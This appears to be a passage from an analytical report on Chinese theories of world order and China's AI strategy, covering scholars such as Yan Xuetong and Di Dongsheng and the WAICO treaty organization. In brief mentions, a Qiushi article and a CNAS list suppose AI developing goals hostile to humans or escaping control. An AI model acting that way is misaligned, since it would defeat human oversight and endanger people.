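There is better evidence that Xi has encouraged the wider Confucian revival. The notes to Li Xin's review list Xi's visit to Qufu, Confucius's home town, in November 2013, and his speech to an international Confucian association in September 2014. By 2017 Ge could no longer dismiss talk of tianxia as scholars' imagination, although by then he worried most about Confucians who wanted to remake China's own government. The legal scholar Liang Zhiping connects talk of tianxia with official ideology at much greater length. Reading the China Dream's *Liang Zhiping on Tianxia and Ideology*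 notes that Liang could write more freely about Xi's role because he published in Taiwan.

Hopwood-Phillips is probably right about how the state uses tianxia, but wrong to treat it as a guiding theory. A government that wants to change the existing order can use Zhao's description of a failed world without wanting his remedy, an authority above states. That remedy would be very awkward for a government that defends national sovereignty so firmly. In an interview that Li Xin describes, the late Benedict Anderson, a historian of nationalism, dismissed tianxia talk as self-intoxicated nonsense. He said Chinese officials should leave the UN at once if they really believed that China was not a nation-state.

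## How do other Chinese scholars justify leadership by one strong state?

Zhao Tingyang wants an institution that stands above every state. Other Chinese scholars mostly leave states in charge, so they have to explain how a very strong one should behave. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University argues openly that a dominant state should lead the rest, and Jiang Shigong, a law professor at Peking University, comes close to saying the same. Qin Yaqing and Ren Xiao, both international relations scholars, describe orders that could work without a single leader, and the historian Xu Jilin wants an order with no centre.

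Xiong and colleagues note that Chinese scholars reach policymakers through consultations, conferences and internal reports, and that officials use the same channels to tell scholars what they want. China Books Review (2026) reports that policymakers are already trying to put Chinese thinkers' ideas into practice, especially in the Global South.

| Scholar | Who may lead | What makes it legitimate | What the leader owes | What would count as failure |
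|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | The dominant state, Chinese or not | Consistent moral conduct | To obey the rules before enforcing them | Broken promises and double standards |
| Qin | No fixed leader | Trust built up over years of dealings | Constant negotiation and compromise | Relationships that turn into antagonism |
| Ren | No single leader, since states have different roles | Respect for unlike political systems | Cooperation without demands for political change | Pressure on others to become alike |
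| Jiang | A civilization that can tame "world empire", preferably China's | A moral purpose beyond wealth and power | Shared development and support for the UN | Another order based on force |
| Xu | Nobody by right, though China has a special responsibility | Values that all peoples can share | Equal treatment of other nations | A new order with China at its centre |

Yan defines failure himself, by describing worse kinds of leadership. For the other four, the last column is an inference from what they recommend.

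### Yan Xuetong's humane authority

The contrast between humane authority (wangdao) and rule by force (badao) is more than 2,000 years old. The Confucian philosopher Mencius held that a ruler who relies on force needs a large state, because people submit to him only while they are too weak to resist. He thought a humane ruler could start with a small state, because people would follow him willingly. Xunzi, a later Confucian and Yan's main classical source, allowed for a ruler between the two, who was not especially virtuous but kept his word.

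In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), Yan turned this into a ranking of international leaders. He asks whether other states can trust the leader, and whether it holds friends and rivals to the same standards.

1. **Humane authority.** The leader keeps its promises and applies the same standards to everyone, including itself.
2. **Hegemony (baquan).** Allies can trust it, but it has a double standard and uses force against rivals.
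3. **Anemocracy (hunyong).** It is neither trustworthy nor consistent. It bullies weak states and gives way to strong ones.
4. **Tyranny (qiangquan).** It consistently relies on force, so nobody trusts it.

Yan uses baquan in a milder sense than the official one, because he ranks two kinds of leadership below it. He also uses wangdao in his own way. Xiong and colleagues point out that the word literally means "the kingly way" and often refers to good government within one country.

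Like many Western realists, Yan starts from a world without a government, in which states tend to use force to get what they want. He doubts that moral rules will spread just because states deal with one another. A dominant power has to establish them, and it must follow them first, whereas the leader in most hegemonic orders imposes rules on weaker states. Others may then imitate the dominant power, and it gains the authority to reward states that obey and punish those that don't. If China wanted to ban AI attacks on power grids, for example, it would first have to give up such attacks itself.

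Yan thinks good conduct also benefits the state itself. He calculates a state's overall capability by adding up its military, economic and cultural strength and multiplying the total by the quality of its political leadership. Credibility abroad is part of that leadership, so a state that breaks its promises gets less out of its other strengths. Suppose a lead in AI gave China a total strength of 60 to America's 40. If China's leadership scored 0.5 and America's 0.9, China's overall capability would be 30 and America's 36. Nobody can measure leadership this precisely, but the formula shows why Yan doesn't expect technology alone to decide who leads.

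In a 2020 article, *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age*, Yan argued that digital superiority was becoming the core of the competition between China and the United States. The article concerns two leading powers, so what he would ask of a single dominant power has to be inferred from his general theory.

Yan's theory does not reserve leadership for China. According to Xiong and colleagues, his practical example of a humane authority is the United States under Franklin Roosevelt. Yan also rejects the idea of a separate "Chinese School" of international relations and wants theories that apply everywhere. Still, Xiong and colleagues think one could read his work as a call for China to replace the United States as guarantor of the world's rules. They expect some conflict if China tried, unless its leaders wanted only a larger share of power within existing institutions.

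Their most serious objection is that some states may not choose moral conduct even if it brings benefits. Yan also assumes that everyone already recognises the same moral principles, but governments disagree about what justice requires, and a dominant power would have the most influence over the answer.

Yan's theory offers a reply to the first part. When great powers compete for followers, the one that behaves better gains more support, so rivalry gives a leader a reason to be moral. This fits the Roosevelt case well, since he needed allies to win a war. The reply is much weaker for an AI-dominant China, because a state that no other can match has little need to compete for followers. Under Yan's formula, a careless leader still has something to lose, but a state with a very large lead could break many promises and stay ahead.

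### Qin Yaqing's relationships

Yan relies on one state to uphold rules, but Qin Yaqing doubts that rules are enough. He begins his case by arguing that many Western theories of international relations follow the German philosopher Hegel in treating opposites as locked in conflict until one conquers or absorbs the other. Qin prefers the Daoist view of yin and yang as opposites that depend on each other. He argues that states' interests, and even their identities, likewise depend on their relationships with others.

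Qin therefore sees order as something states do rather than a condition they reach, consisting of "continual negotiation, bargaining, concession, coordination, and balance of relations". His examples include ASEAN and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. He values the talks and growing trust there, even if the visible results are limited.

For Qin, trust comes from moral conduct within a relationship, and states try to deepen the relationship for its own sake as well as for what it brings them. In much Western theory, by contrast, one state trusts another if it calculates that the other would rather cooperate than take advantage of it. Xiong and colleagues see a resemblance between Qin's view and China's practice of building partnerships instead of alliances, though they do not show that Qin's work led to the practice.

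Qin accepts that rules have often succeeded and wants relationships to complement them. But he does not explain how to combine the two, beyond claiming that culture determines which one a state prefers. Xiong and colleagues object that if he is right about culture, the likely result is several competing orders rather than a global one. Qin answers that rules and relationships don't contradict each other and that a single model could include both. This is plausible in general, since business partners often have both a contract and a long friendship.

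The harder problem for Qin's theory is whether good relationships can protect a weaker country from a dominant one. Xiong and colleagues do not apply the theory to AI, but the earlier example of a country whose hospitals run on a Chinese system illustrates the problem. A rule might oblige the supplier to give a year's notice before ending the service. A good relationship would protect the country least when the two governments quarrelled, which is when it would need the notice. ASEAN is weak evidence on this point because none of its members is strong enough to dominate all the others.

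### Ren Xiao's symbiosis

Ren Xiao and his colleagues in Shanghai take the word gongsheng, "symbiosis", from biology, where it can mean different species living together to their mutual benefit. They argue that the American-led order rests on "homogeneous symbiosis", the belief that states must be alike to cooperate reliably. As evidence, they can cite the American scholar John Ikenberry, who wrote that democracies are particularly willing to work together under shared rules.

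Ren thinks this belief causes conflict. If cooperation depends on similarity, a powerful democracy will distrust states that are different and press them to change, sometimes by force. He proposes "heterogeneous symbiosis", in which states accept their differences as permanent and even see them as an advantage. Trust in a country would not depend on whether it was a democracy.

States would still have different roles. The Shanghai scholars compare the world to an orchestra, which needs different instruments, and they think each state's natural and social endowments should determine its part. This resembles comparative advantage, the economic theory that countries gain from specialising and trading. But unlike many liberals, Ren and his colleagues would not use the benefits of trade to encourage political change.

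Under the theory, a Chinese AI supplier could sell to democracies and dictatorships on the same terms. Governments that resent Western conditions on aid would probably welcome that, but the people whom some of those governments watch would welcome it less. Xiong and colleagues criticize the theories of Qin, Ren and Zhao more generally for protecting diversity among states but not among the people inside them. They add that ethnic and religious minorities might therefore demand states of their own.

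Ren can answer that outside attempts to protect individuals have often done harm, and that many conflicts under the present order began with pressure on states to become more like the West. That is a fair argument against forced democratisation, but it doesn't justify doing without milder protections, such as refusing to sell a surveillance system to a government that would use it against a minority.

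The orchestra analogy raises another difficulty, because someone has to assign the parts. If China built the world's best AI while other countries supplied minerals, electricity and customers, each would contribute what it now has, and everyone might benefit. But the arrangement could also keep the other countries from ever developing their own AI. Ren and his colleagues say that states should cooperate as equals. Yet they also draw on Confucian roles such as prince and minister, and their favourite historical example is the tributary system, in which states had plainly unequal roles.

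### Jiang Shigong's world empire

Jiang Shigong is more interested in how power has worked than in how states ought to live together. He describes a state as a fairly uniform political community, and an empire as a very large one that holds different peoples together, either because they acquiesced after a conquest or because its civilization attracts them. He thinks most of human history is a history of empires and that theories built around the nation-state obscure this.

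In *The End of Civilizations and the World Empires*, Jiang (2022) divides that history into two ages. In the first, several regional empires each rested on a religious or moral tradition. European voyages of discovery then connected the empires' ports, and merchants began to move wealth in ways that emperors could not control. Over several centuries, trade, science and finance replaced the old orders with a single "world empire". Britain ran version 1.0 after defeating Napoleon in 1815. The United States runs version 2.0, which combines control of technology, trade and finance with military alliances, international law and an ideology of human rights.

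Jiang argues that every expansion of world empire provokes resistance, a pattern he calls the "two-way movement" of world history. He adapted the idea from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that societies try to protect themselves when markets expand. France, Germany and the Soviet Union each challenged the British or American order. Jiang thinks these clashes strengthened world empire, and he sees China's rise as another such challenge.

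Jiang uses the same classical terms as Yan, but for periods of history instead of kinds of leaders. In his account, the regional empires practised wangdao because they measured people against a moral ideal, while world empire practises badao because it ranks societies by strength, which depends above all on technology. He says humanity is in a dark period because the old humane order has gone and a universal one has not yet arrived. He wants a "civilizational subject" to steer and tame world empire, and he hopes a revived Chinese civilization can rescue mankind from its "barbaric" order.

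Jiang leaves the form of that future order open. Corvinák's *Chinese Political Thought between Nation and World* (2023) reads a 2019 essay by Jiang as a prophecy of a China-centred "world empire 2.0". By 2022 Jiang was using "2.0" for the American empire, and he did not number its successor. In the 2022 essay, he presents China's alternative as the community with a shared future, which he bases on the phrase "all under heaven as one family".

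Technology is central to his account of the present. He expects China and the United States to keep trading consumer goods and culture while they compete fiercely, and perhaps separate, in technology, supply chains and finance. He mentions AI only once in the 2022 essay, in passing, when he says that as algorithms come to rule, robots may replace people and history may end in an age of robot rule.

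Jiang does not draw the more important implication of his theory for AI. If badao means ranking societies by their technology, a commanding Chinese lead in AI would be a victory by that standard. It would show that China could take over world empire, but not that China would change how world empire works. Jiang would need other evidence that a new moral order had begun, and he does not say what that evidence would be.

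Jiang was more reassuring a year later in *World Empire and the Return of Civilization*, a talk at Fudan University in June 2023. He said that China would defend the authority of the United Nations and would neither reclaim lost territory nor rebuild the sphere of influence of the tributary system. The promise about territory presumably excludes Taiwan, which he calls "China's Taiwan".

In his introduction to the talk, the historian David Ownby, who has translated several hundred pages of Jiang's work, calls Jiang a frequent apologist for Xi's government and regrets that his analysis of China is rarely as sharp as his analysis of everyone else. The talk supports this complaint. Jiang warns that Russia, Turkey and India are invoking ancient civilizations in ways that lead to territorial expansion, but he exempts China, whose revival he considers peaceful and modern.

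His positions are also hard to reconcile. According to Reading the China Dream's *Jiang Shigong on Empire* (2019), he suggested in the earlier essay that China would fill the vacuum left by the failed American and Soviet empires, and treated the ideology of the sovereign nation-state as something to be "transcended". In the 2023 talk, however, he praised China for defending the system of sovereign states.

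Jiang replies with a distinction from Zhang Weiwei of Fudan. A "civilization-state" revives an old empire and tries to take back its lands. A "civilizational state" is a modern country that draws its moral foundation from its traditions and supports the UN. The distinction doesn't show which kind China is. Only China's conduct could show that, and India or Turkey could just as easily claim to be the second kind.

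An earlier text by Jiang provides a stronger objection to any Chinese world empire. *A History of Empire Without Empire* (Jiang, 2021) introduced Chinese readers to the British historian John Darwin, who concluded that Eurasia has always resisted "a single great ruler, or one set of rules". Jiang took this as a warning that America's attempt to build a new Roman Empire would fail. If Darwin is right, China should expect the same resistance, including from neighbours that now complain about Washington.

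### Xu Jilin's order without a centre

Xu Jilin objects to much of the confidence behind such schemes. Ownby's *Introduction to Xu Jilin* describes a pride "bordering on arrogance" among many Chinese intellectuals, who are quick to offer their country as a model. Xu wrote his main essay on tianxia in 2015 to answer Confucian revivalists and others who insist that Chinese civilization is unique. Reading the China Dream describes his aim as reclaiming the Chinese tradition for liberal ends.

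Xu keeps traditional tianxia's ideal of civilization but drops its view of China as the centre of the world. *The New Tianxia* (Xu, 2018), the English version of the essay, argues for a "new Chinese universalism". Xu wants China to promote values because they are good for everyone, and he wants nations to deal with each other as equals, with none at the centre. He shares this hope with Zhao, but his proposal does not require a world government.

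By this standard, no state could earn the right to lead by being powerful or even good, but China would still have a special task. In a passage that Corvinák quotes, Xu calls China "a global nation that bears Hegel's 'world spirit'" and says it must take responsibility for the world. The phrase is odd for someone who wants no centre, because Hegel thought that the world spirit belonged to one leading people in each period of history, and that other peoples had no rights against it.

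In *Whither Chinese IR*, Chu (2020) argues that Chinese theorists often follow cues from the state and overlook their own ethnocentrism. Chu chose Xu as a test case because Xu explicitly tries to avoid ethnocentrism, but still found internal tensions and a China-centred point of view in Xu's work.

A defender of Xu could reply that he gives China a responsibility rather than a privilege. Xu writes mainly for Chinese readers, so he discusses what China should do, as an American liberal might discuss America's duties without wanting an American empire. This answers part of the charge, but if China alone worked out the universal values and offered them to everyone else, it would be at the centre again, even if its intentions were modest.

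AI would make this a practical problem too, because developers have to decide how their systems answer questions about politics, history and religion. If most of the world used Chinese systems, the kind of order Xu wants would require people in other countries to share in those decisions. Letting them download the finished model would not be enough, although open weights would help those with the skill and computing power to retrain it.

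## How do Chinese strategists expect AI to become international influence?

Yan Xuetong and Xu Jilin discuss how a strong state should treat others, while Chinese strategists who write about AI focus more on how a state becomes that strong. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University in Beijing proposes doing this by spreading cheap Chinese AI through the developing world before American companies can spread theirs.

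### Why officials connect technology with world order

In December 2017 Xi Jinping told Chinese ambassadors that the world faced "major changes unseen in a century", and officials have repeated the phrase ever since. It refers mainly to a shift of power away from the West, but officials also regularly include a new technological revolution among the changes. In his report to the 2022 party congress, Xi mentioned that revolution and the shift in the balance of power close together.

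The idea that AI drives international influence comes from Marxism. Marx held that a society's productive forces, roughly its tools, machines and skills, shape the relations between its people and eventually its politics. Applied to states, this suggests that the country that first masters a new productive force will grow richer and better armed, and that the international order will adjust to it.

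Many Chinese thinkers had drawn a similar lesson from their own history. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* recalls the reformer Kang Youwei, who saw foreign powers repeatedly defeat China in the late 19th century. Kang concluded that Europe's strength came from its material power and had nothing to do with philosophy. Deng Xiaoping put science and technology at the centre of his reforms after 1978 for much the same reason.

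AI fits easily into this way of thinking. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes Xi telling the Politburo in 2018 that AI was "a key strategic lever" in global technological competition. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued an "AI plus" plan for using the technology throughout the economy. The plan used Marx's terms, predicting a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" and deep changes in the relations of production.

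This explains why Chinese leaders expect AI to make the country stronger, but not how a stronger China would get other countries to follow it.

### Di Dongsheng and the countryside

In a September 2025 essay for a Renmin University journal, Di tried to explain how AI could become international influence. He often talks with officials from several ministries but does not speak for them. The essay, translated as *China's AI Strategy*, compares American AI development to a Daoist's search for immortality. Di thinks Americans expect a large general model to have a sudden enlightenment, reach the "singularity" and then improve itself ever faster. In his view, they hope to defeat China by getting there first and fear that China will beat them to it.

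In his account, Chinese developers are more like experienced craftsmen. They fit AI to particular jobs in mines, ports, hospitals and even battlefields, and they depend on revenue from customers. His main example is MegaRobo, whose automated laboratories run experiments around the clock for drug and semiconductor makers. He was even more impressed by its café, where two robotic arms can make a thousand drinks a day and the human manager only restocks supplies.

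Di suspects that the singularity will never come, because AI may keep approaching it without reaching it. He expects the AI boom to become hysterical between 2026 and 2030 and then collapse like the dot-com bubble, and he advises investors to hold gold, silver and Chinese currency in the meantime. Some of his evidence now looks outdated, such as his report that some firms found programmers more efficient without AI.

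Di accepts that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also build general models. But American companies mostly keep their best models closed, while the Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. Di thinks this openness prevents an American monopoly and brings foreign countries and developers over to the Chinese side. He compares it to Mao Zedong's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built up strength in rural areas before they challenged their opponents in the cities. Developing countries are the countryside in this comparison, and the cities are presumably the United States and its rich allies.

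Lin Biao, Mao's defence minister, applied the image to the whole world in 1965 to call for revolution. Di wants customers, but Mao's campaign ended with the Communists taking the cities, so foreign readers could reasonably find the comparison threatening.

Di divides the competition into computing power, algorithms and data. He believes that American chip controls have pushed China into building its own supply chain, and he expects a Chinese "counterattack" in chips within five years. He also thinks a shortage of electricity will hold the United States back. Algorithms depend on talent, and he admits that China loses many of its best researchers to higher pay in America. He also credits the Chinese with an ethnic gift for mathematics, but his evidence is little more than photographs of Olympiad winners and research teams. He argues that data and cash flow may ultimately decide the competition,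 because whoever can get both from the more than six billion people outside China and the United States will improve faster.

Di therefore proposes a loop in which the Chinese state helps to get a product adopted abroad, its users supply data and money, developers use these to improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. To start the loop, he would use "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure". The products would include self-driving cars, household robots, teaching aids, and surgical and even military systems. He argues that China should take the market as cheaply as it can, "even at a loss if necessary".

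Free models don't contribute much to Di's loop, which depends mainly on services and machines that stay connected to their makers. If a hospital in Nairobi downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer gets no patient data or fee and can't switch the model off during a dispute. If the hospital instead subscribes to a diagnostic service on a Chinese company's servers, the company may get both data and money, and it can withdraw the service. Open models may still win goodwill and get foreign programmers used to Chinese tools.

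Diplomatic pressure is also a poor way to win support. A government that adopts Chinese AI because Beijing pressured it has a good reason to look for another supplier. Di's plan could make countries depend on China without gaining the consent that distinguishes leadership from domination.

### How well would the plan work?

Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, introduced the translation. She agreed with Di that third countries might decide the competition, and she thought China was already beginning to compete for their markets and data as he recommends. But she thought Di, who mocks the American faith in superintelligence, was too easy on China. She considers Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems "no less messianic". She wrote that China may also have an AI bubble, although its economy is designed to tolerate inefficiency and falling profits.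 Selling AI abroad at a loss would presumably make such a bubble larger.

Arcesati also wondered whether Washington might be helping China by accident, now that it had become less interested in tightening chip controls and more interested in spreading American AI abroad. She saw China's recent restrictions on mineral exports as a possible step towards a world that depends on cheap Chinese AI, since chips and data centres need those minerals.

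Some of Di's plan is working. In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a round-up of the think tank's research, Vivek Chilukuri describes Chinese open-weight models as increasingly popular around the world because they are free and users can customise them. In the same round-up, CNAS researchers accuse Chinese developers of "adversarial distillation", which means using American models without permission to extract their capabilities. If the best Chinese models depend heavily on this, Chinese developers still need American models.

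Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Safety is one possible reason, because tests of dangerous capabilities are unreliable and nobody can recall an open model after its release. This closure had not happened by November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would not necessarily ruin Di's plan, because customers used to Chinese tools might pay for the next version, and a paid service would give China more leverage than a free download.

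### Chinese writers who see it differently

Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, was much less confident a few months before Di's essay appeared. He wrote in *Social order in age of artificial intelligence* (Zheng, 2025) that the meaningful competition was among a few big American companies. DeepSeek had broken their near-monopoly, he wrote, but it had built on open-source work and somebody might soon overtake it. This looks too gloomy now that Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

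Zheng's other worries have held up better. He points out that AI empowers countries very unequally, because most of them cannot develop it themselves. He also fears what he calls "artificial ignorance", because he thinks that the easier AI is to get and the more people use it, the more it harms their intelligence. Di wants to put Chinese AI into the world's schools and homes. If Zheng is right, a country that accepted Di's offer could lose some of the skills it would need to do without Chinese AI.

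Lu Chuanying of Tongji University takes AGI more seriously than Di does, regarding it as a strategic asset that markets alone cannot develop safely. In a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, he contrasts a "model-centric" American path with a Chinese path that treats AI as general-purpose infrastructure, with the state spreading computing power, data and applications through the economy. Di draws a similar contrast, but Lu doesn't think the Chinese path is better. He argues that the American path may bring faster breakthroughs but risks getting stuck on a single technical approach, while the Chinese path is steadier but harder to coordinate, and its breakthroughs are harder to predict.

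Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University wrote in July 2026 that superintelligence was turning from something imagined into a real problem. They consider it short-sighted to think of AI as a tool, which Di's craftsman more or less is. In their view, superintelligence would break with everything before it by becoming a new actor in the economy. They also observe that countries sometimes accept a common order only because they have to, and leave it when they become strong. They do not apply this to China, but it is another reason for caution about Beijing's 2005 pledge never to seek hegemony.

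Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a more authoritative warning on 16 November 2026. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article said that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take the article as the journal's own view. It does not call for slowing AI development, but it is hard to reconcile with Di's suggestion that superintelligence is a comforting American dream.

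### Is China trying to build AGI?

Di's plan requires only good, cheap products, whereas a state that wanted AGI might be trying to get a lead that nobody could match.

In a CNAS study, Jacob Stokes considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that China's approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made the best-known case that China is not racing to build AGI in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published by The Wire China in 2025. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods probably can't reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. The government was instead helping ordinary firms adopt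 AI, hoping to move the economy away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution likewise told a congressional committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

The Jamestown Foundation argues instead that the Chinese government wants both breakthroughs and applications, because applications bring in money and public support while breakthroughs free China from reliance on foreign technology. Its best evidence comes from local government. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In 2025 Shanghai announced its own programme, which listed several subfields of AGI.

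Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term for AGI begins with *tongyong*, which can also mean "general-purpose". The Ideas Letter points out that the word suggests something in wide use, without the grand ambition of the English term. Jamestown takes a reference to *tongyong* AI models in a 2017 government plan as an early sign of the goal, but Lu maintains that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Jamestown also argues that the State Council "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark in its "AI plus" plan. This claim is weaker, because the plan is mostly about applications and the argument relies heavily on the word "effectively".

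Many Chinese researchers do not expect ever larger language models to lead to AGI. American Affairs describes a school of thought that prefers "embodied AI", in which robots and self-driving cars learn from the physical world. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a subsidy for robots is industrial policy, AGI research or both.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were right to reject the picture of a Chinese Manhattan Project, but their essay is over a year old. By November 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Many Chinese developers seem to want AGI, and the government increasingly seems to want it too. There is still no public evidence that the government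 would sacrifice applications to get it.

### Five ways AGI could change the balance of power

If one country did build AGI, CNAS sees five ways in which it could affect the balance of power between China and the United States:

1. Faster economic growth and more productive capacity
2. Greater influence over the world's information
3. New military capabilities
4. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control
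5. Political effects that follow from the others

CNAS sets a general condition that AGI must be able to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. It expects that this will sometimes be unworkable.

Di and the State Council expect AI to bring China influence mostly through economic growth. That growth is limited because AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six years to test on patients. An AI that designed it ten times faster would shorten the whole process only from 10 years to 6.4. Di's plan to sell AI at a loss would also give part of the benefit to China's customers.

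China would gain influence over information when people abroad ask Chinese AI systems about the news or history. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke acknowledge that Chinese models often censor sensitive political topics. Di does not propose using AI this way and is much more interested in collecting foreigners' data than in changing their opinions. This influence would be limited because users can switch to another system or retrain an open model.

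Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that AI could help the stronger military power find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces, so the weaker side might feel it had to use its weapons before losing them. A country could therefore "win the race but lose security". This seriously limits the third mechanism, because a military lead is worth less if it makes nuclear war more likely. Di mentions military AI only as something to use and export.

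The Fudan paper and the Qiushi article focus mainly on the fourth mechanism. A serious accident could weaken the country that caused it, or it could harm every country and leave the balance of power much as it was. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that other governments might mistake an accident for an attack, especially if it involved hacking. Di says very little about this, which is the largest gap in his essay.

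Di is much better on political effects. He expects AI to destroy far more jobs than it creates and to divide people into those who control AI and those whom it controls. Governments would then give the most to whoever they feared most, which he calls "distribution according to disruption". He concludes that competition between great powers may depend on whose institutions adapt best. That could help or hurt China, and Di does not claim to know which.

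Di's main mechanism is to make other countries depend on cheap Chinese products, which does not quite match any of CNAS's five. CNAS is aware of the danger, since it wants Washington to counter "authoritarian digital infrastructure" and offer other countries an alternative. But its five mechanisms begin with AGI, which Di's plan does not need to get started. China would not need to overtake the United States in AI, because a hospital that needs a cheap diagnostic system may not care that an American one scores slightly higher.

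## What has China already built to govern AI internationally?

While Di Dongsheng's plan is about selling Chinese AI abroad, Chinese diplomats have been working on international rules for AI. Between 2023 and 2026, they went from a list of principles to a treaty organization in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It had 38 members by November 2026, but China was still setting it up.

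### From principles to a treaty

Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, identifies two of its principles as the groundwork for WAICO. The first is that states should respect each other's sovereignty over how they use AI, which limits what foreigners can demand of a government. The second is that the world should develop AI as a public good, under the UN, so that poorer countries do not fall further behind. This gives those countries a basis for making demands of rich ones.

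In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on AI "capacity-building", which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment they lack. The resolution is not binding, but it linked AI to development and national sovereignty (Basu, 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*). China and Zambia also chair a "group of friends" of 80 countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on AI capacity-building.

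Premier Li Qiang then proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he also presented a 13-point action plan covering areas including safety, computing infrastructure and data standards. The plan called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, yet WAICO is outside the UN system. Basu expects China to use WAICO to reach agreement among friendly states and then take a common position to the UN. He made that forecast two months before WAICO was founded, and the organization has not yet done enough to test it.

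### Who joined and who stayed out

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, the state broadcaster CCTV reported: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. On 6 November China became the first country to ratify the agreement. On 9 November a Foreign Ministry spokesman put the total at 38, though Xinhua did not name the newest member.

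SESEC lists the 37 members known by name: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). A Chinese science exchange centre estimates that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate is somewhat high. The 37 countries have about 3.3 billion people, roughly 40 percent of the world total, and more than two-fifths of them live in China.

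The list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or any member of the European Union. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are also missing, although they and China all belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. At most one of these missing countries can have joined since, because only the 38th member is unnamed.

WAICO has still won more support than the Global Security Initiative in some countries. Indonesia, which would only "take note" of the security initiative, signed the WAICO agreement on the first day. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference, but Thailand is not on the list of signatories.

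### What WAICO can do

The text of the agreement is public. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, discusses it article by article, and SESEC cites a page for it on Digital Watch, a site about internet policy. The agreement creates only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and subsidiary bodies. Any state may join, and the Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organizations as observers.

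SESEC describes three priorities for WAICO: training people and widening access to AI, supporting the UN's work, and matching countries that want AI with suppliers. China is the only known member with models near the frontier, so those suppliers would probably be mostly Chinese companies.

Much less is known about how members will vote and who will pay. Neither Xinhua's reports of the signing nor SESEC's summary of the agreement covers either subject. Founding treaties usually do, so WAICO's may have rules on both that have attracted little notice. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak institute, Veronika Blablová wrote in August that little was known about how WAICO would be funded or how it would work. SESEC adds that WAICO's leadership was not final either.

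The voting rule would determine whether the other members could restrain China. If each member had one vote and decisions needed a simple majority, any 20 of the 38 could pass a decision that China opposed. If the Council required consensus, any member could block a decision, whether China or a small state such as Lesotho. Votes might also depend on members' contributions, as they largely do in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China has about 26 percent of the votes there, and the most important decisions need 75 percent, so China can block them alone.

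Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. If it did, he asks, how could the UN leave WAICO's work out of its own talks on AI? WAICO has issued no such rules so far. It has only two organs and no court or inspectorate, although the Council could presumably create a subsidiary body to do some inspecting.

What China has built so far is far from Zhao Tingyang's tianxia system. WAICO is an organization of sovereign states that any country can decline to join, and it has no known power to stop the leading developer of AI.

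### What Xi told the conference

The day after the signing, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four points about how countries should treat AI. They concern development, security, civilizations and governance, which are the subjects of his four global initiatives, in the order he announced them. The match is close, but the connection is an inference, because Xi named neither the initiatives nor the "community with a shared future".

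| Line in the speech | Where it comes from | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| AI should bring "shared prosperity" through openness and open source | Global Development Initiative | Open source becomes a form of development aid |
| No "placing one country's security over that of others" | Indivisible security, in the Global Security Initiative | Xi applies the principle to AI by name |
| AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations, and "humanity's common values" should shape it | Global Civilization Initiative | The principle now covers how developers train their models |
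| A "consensus-based" framework that recognises the UN's role | Global Governance Initiative | Xi wants agreement on AI "at an early date" |
| No "new historical injustice in AI" | Official opposition to colonialism, and the priority on development | Exclusion from AI becomes a wrong done to poor countries |
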